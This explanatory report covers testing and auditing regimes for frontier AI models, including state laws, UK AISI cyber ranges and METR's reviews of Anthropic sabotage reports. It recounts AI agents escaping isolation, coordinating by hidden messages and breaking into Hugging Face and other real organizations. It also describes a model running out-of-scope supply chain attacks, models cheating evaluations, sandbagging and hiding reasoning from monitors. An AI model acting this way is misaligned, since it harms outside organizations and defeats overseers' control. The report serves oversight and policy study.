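# Testing and Auditing Frontier AI Models: What the Rules Require, Who Does the Work, and Whether Measurement Research Must Come First

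## What are testing and auditing regimes, and why do they exist?

A testing and auditing regime is a set of rules and institutions for checking whether the most capable AI models, and the companies that build them, pose dangers to the public. Testers measure what a model can do, usually before its developer releases it. Auditors examine the developer and report whether what it says about its own safety work is true. Both activities are new. Britain set up the first government body for testing such models in 2023, and California enacted the first American state law aimed at them in September 2025.

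### The main terms

*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, a digital-rights group in Washington), found that people in the field often use "auditing", "evaluation", "assurance" and "red-teaming" (attacking a system on purpose to find its faults) interchangeably. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal with more than forty authors, gives more exact definitions. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model no more than a year behind the best available, and an evaluation as any activity that measures a property of a model, of the software around it, or of the organization that runs it.

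A pre-release test is an evaluation that measures a model's dangerous capabilities, behavior or safeguards before the developer makes the model available. Safeguards are the refusals, filters and account monitoring that stop users from accessing the dangerous capabilities. An audit is broader, with a third party (neither the developer nor its customer) checking the developer's claims and practices against a stated standard, using non-public information. Bogen points out that independence is a matter of degree and depends on who picks the systems under review, who sets the questions and who decides what to publish.

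The standard is often the developer's own safety framework, a published document on which capabilities the company treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. State laws tie these frameworks to "catastrophic risk". The California statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also arrive by one of the listed routes:

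- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

Information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form does not count. A chatbot that makes its users dependent on it does not count either, though Brundage and colleagues would have auditors examine that harm too.

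The example of an invented company, Tarn Labs, shows how a test differs from an audit. Tarn has a model, Tarn-3, and a safety framework with three promises. It will test every model for its ability to help someone make a pathogen. If a model scores above a set threshold, Tarn will add filters before release. Only twelve employees will have access to the model's weights, which are the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

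For the pre-release test, biologists give Tarn-3 laboratory-planning problems and compare its answers with those of trained virologists. Tarn-3 passes, but its score applies only to the version tested. An auditor starts with Tarn's framework and asks whether the biologists tested the version that Tarn released, whether the filters were running on launch day, and whether the executive who approved the release had read the score. From the server logs, the auditor finds that forty people, not twelve, could access the weights, which questioning the model could not have revealed. But if Tarn had promised very little, it could have kept every promise and received a clean audit report with a dangerous model.

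### Who is covered

A company has to know whether a law applies to it, and "near the best available" is too vague for that. American legislators chose two numerical thresholds, one for training compute and one for revenue. The California act defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning and other material modifications. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations per second without pause, would need about four months to reach that total. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained or begun training such a model and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. Most of the act's duties apply only to companies that meet both conditions. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), outside analysts thought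 in October 2025 that only a few models exceeded the compute threshold. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, and has no revenue condition.

Training compute is a stand-in for danger, chosen because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable, and because a developer knows the figure early. The California act requires a yearly review of its definitions. Under the criteria for that review, a company should be able to tell before training whether the law covers it, the calculation should be simple, and outsiders should be able to check it. These criteria explain the appeal of compute. Brundage and colleagues prefer to define the frontier by capability, which bears more directly on risk, but a statute that did so would be circular, because a developer would have to test a model to learn whether it was required to test it.

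The revenue threshold came out of political bargaining rather than an estimate of where danger begins. An early California Assembly committee analysis records an amendment that set it at $100 million, to avoid overburdening smaller startups. By September 2025, a later Assembly analysis shows, legislators had raised it to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, both "to address opposition concerns". Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* reports that critics also worry companies will train models to just under the compute threshold or arrange their business to stay below the revenue threshold. A fixed compute threshold also becomes less useful as developers learn to get more capability from the same number of operations. The legislature partly acknowledged this in the act's findings, which say that models from smaller companies, or models behind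 the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and warrant further legislation.

### The argument for outside checks

Suppose Tarn announces that Tarn-3 is safe. Tarn chose the tests, ran them and keeps the records. A reader cannot tell how hard the testers tried to make the model misbehave, whether the results would hold outside the laboratory, or whether someone softened a bad finding before publication. Brundage and colleagues say that public information rarely includes these details.

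Tarn also benefits if its model is judged safe. A delayed release costs money and may let a competitor get ahead, and the staff who judge the model's safety work for the people who want to release it. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on such teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early. Even honest staff can talk themselves out of their doubts after spending a year on a model.

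Requiring Tarn to publish everything would not work, because some of the evidence is dangerous or legitimately secret. A full account of how the filters work would show people how to get around them. Developers already withhold the details of how they think a model might help someone build a biological weapon. The California act lets companies redact whatever they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided that they describe and justify the redactions and keep the original for five years. If the public cannot read the evidence and has reason to doubt the developer's summary, someone else has to read it on the public's behalf.

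That reasoning is mostly structural, so it would hold even if every developer had behaved well so far. Direct evidence that outside testers find problems is more limited. Brundage and colleagues cite tests in which the British and American government institutes found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. These cases show that outside testing can work, but not how often it does or what it misses. Some of the paper's authors also work for organizations that evaluate AI models, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would have more work if governments followed the paper's advice.

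However, an outside assessor who arrives for a few weeks will not understand a model as well as the people who built it. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Trust but Verify* that the companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that even experts find it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what they are meant to. A poorly informed auditor could do harm, because readers will trust a clean report from an outsider more than one from the company.

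Giving auditors more access would narrow the gap in knowledge, but it would also expose trade secrets, descriptions of security weaknesses and perhaps model weights to more people, who might leak them or have them stolen. Easing one objection therefore tends to aggravate the other. Brundage and colleagues answer that companies routinely show their accounts to financial auditors and let hired hackers test their networks under strict terms. The Illinois bill would let a developer insist that auditors read documents on its premises and take no copies. The precedent seems good for trade secrets but weaker for model weights, because a thief could run the stolen model without safeguards, which is a more serious harm than the embarrassment a company suffers when its accounts are stolen.

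### From promises to statutes

Outside testing began as a voluntary practice. In July 2023 seven American companies promised the White House that they would let independent experts test their models before release. That October President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report safety tests of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to the government, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* traces the high compute thresholds in later American bills to that order. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute, or UK AISI) in November 2023, and the United States soon set up a counterpart, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), within its standards agency, NIST. Neither institute could compel a developer to hand over a model. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024 sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks. President Trump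 revoked the executive order in January 2025.

California had meanwhile tried to legislate with SB 1047 in 2024. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Governor Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of experts, whose *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach. SB 53 followed in September 2025. It moved beyond voluntary frameworks because, according to its findings, the major developers already published them but not all reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

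New York and Illinois then passed similar laws, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Under the American laws, each company writes its own framework and the state requires the company to follow it. Ziosi and colleagues defend this approach as a way to avoid both the risk of entrenching bad policy with early rules and the risk of leaving the public exposed with late ones. They argue that it makes companies produce evidence on which later rules can be based. But the law firm Akerman notes that neither California nor New York yet has a clear mechanism for checking that a developer follows its framework. Of the three states, only Illinois requires a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains.

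### The incidents of July 2026

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, reported a break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the whole intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system, meaning models that act through software tools without a person directing each step. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models were undergoing an internal cybersecurity evaluation, with reduced safeguards, when they got around the controls that should have isolated them from the internet and from one another. It reports that they then broke into outside systems while looking for ways to pass the evaluation.

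According to OpenAI's account, the model behind most of the activity was an internal research model that the company never meant to release, so a rule requiring tests only before release would not have covered it. OpenAI also reports that one of its teams had noticed agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not understand what was happening. An audit might find this kind of failure to pass information along within a company, but a test of the model would not.

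OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, to investigate. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. When the researchers pointed to gaps in what they had been given, OpenAI asked them back and supplied more data.

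The terms of the investigation were far from those of an audit. OpenAI set the dates and the questions. Its internal investigation, its planned fixes and the later compromise of its infrastructure were out of scope. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR states that, except where noted in the report, the redactions removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. The investigators stand by their findings, but admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and say this affected judgment calls in the drafting. An auditor with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about this.

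After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). In each, a Claude model had reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported.

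The movement for outside review began before these incidents, as the California and New York laws show, but the incidents gave its supporters cases to cite. METR has since urged developers to log such misbehavior systematically and investigate the worst of it in depth. Ideally, METR would have independent researchers do the investigating, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports. By September, CDT was describing "a growing chorus" of policymakers, industry leaders and advocates in favor of independent assessment.

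## What happens in a pre-release test?

A pre-release test starts with a way someone could use a model to do harm, and ends with a written judgment on whether the model has reached a threshold in its developer's safety framework. Testers can check whether the model is able to do that harm (a capability test), whether it does harmful things nobody asked for (a behavior test), and whether its safeguards hold up (a safeguard test).

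Developers use capability tests to determine how strong their safeguards have to be. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, describes a two-stage process in its guide *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. The company first checks whether a model crosses a capability threshold. If it does, the company adds safeguards and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A high capability score alone therefore does not show that a release would be dangerous, and a low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to raise it.

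Safeguard tests cover the product the public will use. They reveal little about the danger inside the company, where staff may run the model with fewer safeguards, as OpenAI did in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in. They also don't show what a thief could do with copied weights.

Behavior tests can give a developer a reason to retrain a model, monitor it more closely or withhold it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". But good behavior in a test is weak evidence of good behavior elsewhere, as OpenAI has acknowledged about the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. On September 9, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report of test results published with the model, to add that an absence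 of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

### From a threat to a set of tasks

Suppose Tarn Labs fears that a criminal with little training could use Tarn-3 to take over a company's computer network. Its staff write down who the attacker is, what he wants and what he already knows, then ask security specialists which part of the attack he would fail at today. The test should measure whether the model can do that part. Tarn makes these choices because the framework is its own, and it can make them long before the model is finished.

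An outside tester can dispute the choice of test. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a test meant to measure help with biological weapons. A reviewer would ask whether questions about pathogens measure the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology.

Testers cannot let a model attack a real company, so they choose tasks that stand in for an attack. The simplest are lists of questions with known answers. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. These puzzles test one skill at a time, while a real attacker has to combine dozens of steps across many machines. UK AISI began with public puzzles of this kind, then built its own cyber ranges, or simulated networks of computers. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that the puzzles were too simple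 and unrealistic, and that they represented defenders' monitoring poorly.

Building good tasks can take far longer than running them. UK AISI spent five months building its hardest range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A tester who started building such a range when the model arrived would finish long after the release.

### Access and elicitation

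The developer decides when outsiders receive the model, which version they get and how long they may keep it. The right version depends on the purpose of the test. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that testers measuring capability may want a version with limited safety training, since a refusal doesn't show whether the model could do the task. Testers checking safeguards need a version with the safeguards that users will face. Testers repeating the developer's own tests need a nearly identical model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, which the Forum admits is often difficult to arrange.

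The next step is elicitation, the effort to draw out the model's best performance. The tester runs the tasks once and reads the record of each failure. The model may have lacked the skill, or it may have failed for an incidental reason, such as losing its notes halfway through or having no tool to open a certain kind of file. The tester fixes the incidental problems, rewrites the instructions, adds tools, sometimes trains the model further on similar problems, and runs the tasks again. The tester also lets the model use more tokens (the fragments of text it reads and writes) to see whether the score keeps rising.

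A test's budget can change its result. On its suite of short cyber tasks, UK AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task and uses simple supporting software so that it can compare new models with old ones. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under the token limit, and also solved the sixth every time when the limit was removed. On the ranges, UK AISI allows up to 100 million tokens, and scores were still rising at that point. A capability score is therefore a minimum, and the time and money available for testing determine how close it comes to the model's real limit.

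### Scoring and comparison

Capture-the-flag challenges are easy to score because the model either retrieves the hidden text or does not. On a range, testers count the steps the model completed. Plans for laboratory work need a judge who knows the subject. A model can also reach the answer by a route that the test was not meant to allow. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers therefore have to check both whether the model succeeded and how.

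A model's test score means little without a human score to compare it with. UK AISI gave its chemistry and biology questions to people with doctorates or equivalent professional experience, who scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. Frontier models have since far surpassed the biology score, but the institute adds that knowledge alone does not make a model as useful in a laboratory as a trained researcher.

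Testers get closer to the threat by comparing people who have the model with people who do not. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that, in a UK AISI study, non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. This comparison measures the difference the model makes, which is what a safety framework is usually about. Recruiting volunteers and running such a study would probably take longer than the week or two before a release.

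The quick alternative is to compare the new model with an older one. Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, did this with GPT-6 Astra before its release. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra did substantially better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on easy, medium and hard challenges, and that neither model solved any "elite" challenges. A comparison like this shows whether the danger has grown, but not how large it is unless someone knows how dangerous the older model was.

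### UK AISI's simulated networks

In spring 2026, for example, UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, on a range called The Last Ones. The range is a simulated company network, and an attacker needs 32 steps to get from a first survey of the machines to full control. The institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours, but that estimate isn't based on timed attempts, so it gives only a rough idea of how the model compares with a professional.

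The model began with access to the network and instructions to attack it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and was the first model to finish them. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, against 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates the systems that run industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office computers before reaching those systems, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with them.

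UK AISI later received a newer version of the same model, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to rank models precisely, but a single success shows that a model can complete the whole attack.

UK AISI concluded from the first results only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. The test range had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms, so the institute could not say how well the model would do against a well-defended company.

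The institute then built Zero Energy, a range with stronger security and no deliberately planted route for the attacker, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On December 1 it announced that two had. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

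A mistake in the setup gave the models more access at the start than UK AISI intended. The range had automatic protection but no security staff, and the testers had disabled the models' safeguards. *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped to review the design, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization. Still, if all three models began from the same position, the setup mistake cannot explain why two always succeeded and an older one always failed. The range, which took the institute five months to produce, also no longer separates the best models from each other.

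While comparing two ranges in 122 runs with seven models, UK AISI discovered that agents had acted without permission against real people and organizations. It has since changed the security of its evaluations, and ran Zero Energy without internet access.

### A test of what the model does unasked

On the ranges, the testers told the models to attack. UK AISI's September 2026 test of GPT-6 Astra instead measured whether the model would stay within its assignment. The institute gave the model a security task in a simulation and watched for attacks on software outside the task's scope.

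Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply chain attack, meaning one that reaches its victims through software they rely on, in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did. When UK AISI rewrote the instructions to state exactly which parts of the simulation were in scope, Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment. Sometimes it treated that reply as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

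The percentages do not predict how often Astra would do this in ordinary use. UK AISI had turned off OpenAI's filters for blocking such attacks, and it said the test's main limitation was that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently. The comparison between models is more informative because all three worked on the same kind of task, though a model better at hacking will also complete more of the attacks it begins.

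In OpenAI's own behavior tests, however, Astra was flagged for serious misbehavior less often than Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that a simulation of 54,218 tasks from the Astra system card produced 34 such flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. Both findings can be right, because Astra may misbehave less often than Sol across ordinary work and more often in one particular situation. A developer who had run only the simulation would have missed the problem in that situation.

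This is why evaluators hesitate to generalize. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, that it is "very difficult" to conclude much from results about how a model behaves outside the settings tested. He still thinks behavior tests have some use. In his view, there is now fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat at a task, they are not doing so to serve some long-term goal.

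### Testing the safeguards

Once a model crosses a capability threshold, testers try to get past its safeguards as a determined user would. They look for jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing or arranging requests so that the model gives help it should refuse. The testers choose the methods, and the developer decides which protections are in place and how much to reveal about them.

A common measure of a model's safeguards is how long an expert needs to break them. In its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI found that the time its testers took to find a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats all of a model's safety rules, had grown from minutes to several hours over a few generations of models. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that the testers still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. A safeguard test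 thus estimates how much skill and time an attack would take, but it cannot show that nobody will succeed. The Frontier Model Forum warns that the most dangerous methods may be discovered only after release, when many more people are trying.

In July 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and found two new security flaws that it at first thought were harmless. After further analysis, its team built an attack that worked about half the time and could have let an outsider take over a user's session. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) presents this as outside testing that made a product safer. Although CAISI had early access to learn how the system worked, it attacked the version already on sale, so its findings came too late for the release decision.

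### The written judgment

After the tests, the developer compares the evidence, both its own and that of outside testers, with the thresholds in its framework and decides whether to release the model. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the biology assessment includes tests by CAISI and by SecureBio, a nonprofit that measures what models can do in biology. The cybersecurity assessment includes tests by Irregular, CAISI and UK AISI. UK AISI also tested the cyber safeguards, and Apollo Research tested for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. OpenAI wrote the overall assessment and released the model based on it, with what it called its "strongest set of safeguards to date".

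Unfavorable results go into the same document. The Astra card included UK AISI's finding that the model sometimes attacked targets outside its assignment even under explicit instructions, as Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* notes. OpenAI released Astra anyway, and could defend the decision by noting that UK AISI had turned off the filters. The finding informed readers but did not bind the company. Whether an outside finding should be able to stop a release is a separate question.

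The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the short judgment in the card that OpenAI published with its November models. The company determined that both models met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and its lower "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, and that Astra also met the High threshold for AI self-improvement. It released them with stronger safeguards. According to the card, OpenAI also found in testing that the models had become easier to jailbreak than before, and adjusted what they refuse.

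### How much time testers get

Outside testers say they have too little time for these tests. SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for testing Astra before release, but SecureBio got four. AEF-1, the evaluators' own voluntary standard, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio disclosed the shortfall and said it had reduced the scope of its work, NPR reports. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release and that he expects this to get worse. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blames the companies' bargaining power, which he says lets them almost dictate the terms.

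Irregular, by contrast, thanked OpenAI for its commitment to testing and pointed to how deeply it had been able to evaluate the same model. Its praise may be generous because it needs developers' cooperation for its work, but SecureBio needs that cooperation too and still complained. OpenAI may simply have treated the two testers differently.

A short testing window does the most harm to steps that need repeating. SecureBio's four business days spanned six calendar days, and GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy would have taken almost a third of that time. A tester who discovered a setup error after such a run, as UK AISI did with its range, might not have time to fix it and start again. Elicitation also suffers, because each improvement requires another run.

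Testers could have more time if developers gave them an earlier version of the model, but the released version might perform differently. The later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones twice as many times as the earlier one, and solved a range the earlier one could not. UK AISI concluded that a new version of the same model can change its estimates as much as a new release can. OpenAI faces a similar problem with GPT-5.5 Pro, which is GPT-5.5 with more computing power for each answer. It generally treats results for the ordinary version as good proxies for Pro, and tests Pro separately where it thinks the extra computing power could change the risk. Outside testers get whichever version the developer supplies, and only the developer knows how much the model will change before launch.

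## What does an audit of an AI developer examine?

An auditor of an AI developer verifies specific claims, such as how many operations the company says it used to train a model, and judges the company's systems and practices against a standard. Brundage and colleagues would take that standard from the company's own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practices. But they acknowledge that there is not yet a generally accepted set of criteria detailed enough for this, and that regulations mostly require companies to have a safety policy without specifying much of its content.

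Both jobs cover the whole company. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine its models and the software around them, its computing hardware, and its governance, meaning how the company makes decisions and who answers for them. An auditor who knows how Tarn used its chips last year can spot a training run that Tarn never mentioned. Examining governance helps the auditor decide how much to trust everything else. For example, a risk assessment deserves less trust if its author would have lost a bonus by delaying the release.

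### How a partial view misleads

An auditor can be right about everything she examined and still give readers a false impression of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen.

An audit may cover only the company's best-behaved system. Developers run many models at once, including unfinished versions, previews for partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An audit of OpenAI's public products in June 2026 could have been accurate and favorable without examining the internal research model behind most of the activity in the Hugging Face break-in.

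The system may also change after the audit. Suppose an auditor confirms that Tarn's filters block questions about pathogens, and a month later Tarn loosens them because biology teachers complain about refusals. The model's weights are the same, but the audit report describes a product Tarn no longer sells. Changes to the model itself can matter just as much, as with the two versions of Mythos Preview.

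Parts that look safe separately can be dangerous together. In the Hugging Face break-in, hundreds of OpenAI's agents acted together, and testing one agent alone would not have shown what they would do as a group. Testing parts separately can also overstate the danger, because strong controls may keep a model with worrying abilities from doing much harm.

Finally, a company may secure its product by checking every customer's identity and monitoring every account, but leave the servers that store the model weights poorly protected. Those checks would not apply to someone who stole the weights. Brundage and colleagues know of at least two frontier developers that have lost AI research secrets to theft, and think there are probably many more cases the public has not heard about.

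### Four levels of assurance

Examining everything would be slow and expensive, so most audits will cover only part of a company. Readers of an audit therefore need to know how much confidence its conclusion deserves. Accountants already distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance, and Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI.

| Level | What the auditor can see | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor can conclude | Feasibility, as estimated in January 2026 |
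|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents, for weeks or a few months | Most of what the company states | The tests revealed no glaring danger or gap in this system | Feasible, with early pilots complete |
| 2. Moderate | Key systems in more depth, samples of training logs, records of decisions and incidents, and staff in several departments, for months | The samples are typical and the company is not lying | The company followed its release procedure, and its own test results hold up when repeated | Early to mid-2026, given work on confidentiality and standard methods |
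| 3. High | All models, training data and safety-related communications, over several years | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has run no undisclosed training above an agreed size | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 with heavy investment |
| 4. Very high | Tamper-evident logs, hardware samples and surprise inspections, continuously and by several independent teams | Well-studied cryptography is sound, and nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat | The company kept to agreed limits even if it tried hard to evade them | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 with heavy investment |

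The biggest step is from the second level to the third. An auditor at the first two levels can catch mistakes and sloppiness but will probably miss a deliberate lie. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier developers and the second, as a near-term goal, for the leading ones. They roughly estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for a first-level audit, $1 million or more for a second-level audit, and several million dollars a year for the top levels.

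They also concede that some professions would not call the first level an audit. If a law required an audit without specifying a level, a company could satisfy it with a few weeks of testing and its own assurances.

### Why the top two levels are out of reach

At the higher levels, the auditor has to establish that the company has left out nothing important. For training runs, that means accounting for computing power. Suppose Tarn owns 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, for a total of about 3 × 10^27 operations a year. If Tarn's records left 5% of that unexplained, the gap would be about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, enough to train a frontier model as California defines one. The auditor would need to account for roughly 97% of the chips' capacity to rule that out.

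Even a perfect account of a company's computing use would not reveal that an engineer had switched off a filter or carried the weights out on a USB stick, since neither takes much computing. Brundage and colleagues suggest paying employees who report such acts. They also hope for "proof-of-training" methods, which would let an auditor confirm how a company trained a model without relying on the company's word.

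Secrecy is another obstacle, because the records that would settle an auditor's doubts are often the ones a company most wants to protect. A company could vet auditors closely and show each one only part of the secret material. Cryptographers are working on an alternative, the zero-knowledge proof. With this method, Tarn would publish a digital fingerprint of its model, then prove mathematically that the model with that fingerprint had some property, without revealing the weights. But these proofs still take too much computation for practical use on large models. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried a different method, in which protected hardware lets an outsider test a model without either side revealing its secrets to the other, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

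The auditor would also have to keep monitoring after the first inspection. One proposed tool is a data diode, a one-way link that sends agreed measurements out of a data center and cannot carry commands back in. At the fourth level, auditors would cut open sample chips to look for tampering. Few domestic regulators would want to go that far today, but Brundage and colleagues think the United States and China might need this level of proof to trust each other in an agreement on AI safety. The dates Brundage and colleagues give for the top two levels look optimistic, given how little of this anyone has tried on frontier models.

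### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

In October 2025 Anthropic published a report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models were very unlikely to commit sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, described the exercise as practice for possible future obligations under the company's safety framework. They considered nine routes to catastrophe, such as corrupting safety research or poisoning the training data of later models. Their case rested on three general claims about Opus 4:

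- it was unreliable on complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes;
- it could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing complex work;
- it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that lasted from one conversation to the next.

METR spent about ten weeks checking this argument. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists what Anthropic supplied: the unredacted report, a critique by another Anthropic team, sample data from tests of the model's behavior, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. METR also compared the full report with the public version and judged the redactions reasonable.

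METR then gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. For example, it asked whether Anthropic had trained the model in a way that would quietly lower its scores on dangerous capabilities, and whether anyone had seen the model underperform on purpose. A yes to either question could make the test results worthless, and an outsider could not easily find out by questioning the model.

One item on the checklist exposed an error. Opus 4 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Anthropic relies partly on that reasoning to spot bad intentions. If a developer penalizes a model for suspicious reasoning during training, the model may learn to hide it. Anthropic first answered that the amount of such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic's staff investigated further, found evidence that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the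 company's report.

METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, though these estimates mattered to its assessment. It also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers to the checklist, to see whether their accounts matched. By the time it published, it had interviewed only one, a volunteer, so although it noticed no substantial inconsistency, this was a limited check on the company's answers.

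METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. Its main concern was that Opus 4 might act on a bad goal "instinctually", without writing the goal in its reasoning, where people could see it. METR thought this unlikely because of its experience with earlier models and the limits of what Opus 4 could do. The final review listed three significant and nine minor issues, down from six and 17 in an earlier draft, mostly because Anthropic had improved its report.

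Brundage and colleagues count this among the first audits at the lowest level they define, though three of the paper's authors worked at METR. The classification seems fair, since METR tested Anthropic's reasoning thoroughly but depended on the company for many of the facts.

### The reviews that followed

METR was more critical the next time. In February 2026 it began reviewing a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, and again agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". But METR acknowledged in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that its confidence rested partly on the model having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence nobody can have when deciding whether to release a model.

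Anthropic's case was weakest on the limits of what the model could do by itself. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed that better tools could let the model replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that five of them had first said this was likely or already possible, then changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. It worried that the follow-up had pressured them. METR was also unsure about Anthropic's claim that the model could not have hidden bad goals from the company's tests, partly because the model may have detected that it was being tested.

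Anthropic revised the report in response, and METR dropped two significant and six minor issues. METR (2026) published both versions of its review in March, so readers can see what changed. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not. METR wants future agreements to let a company remove sensitive information but not block a review.

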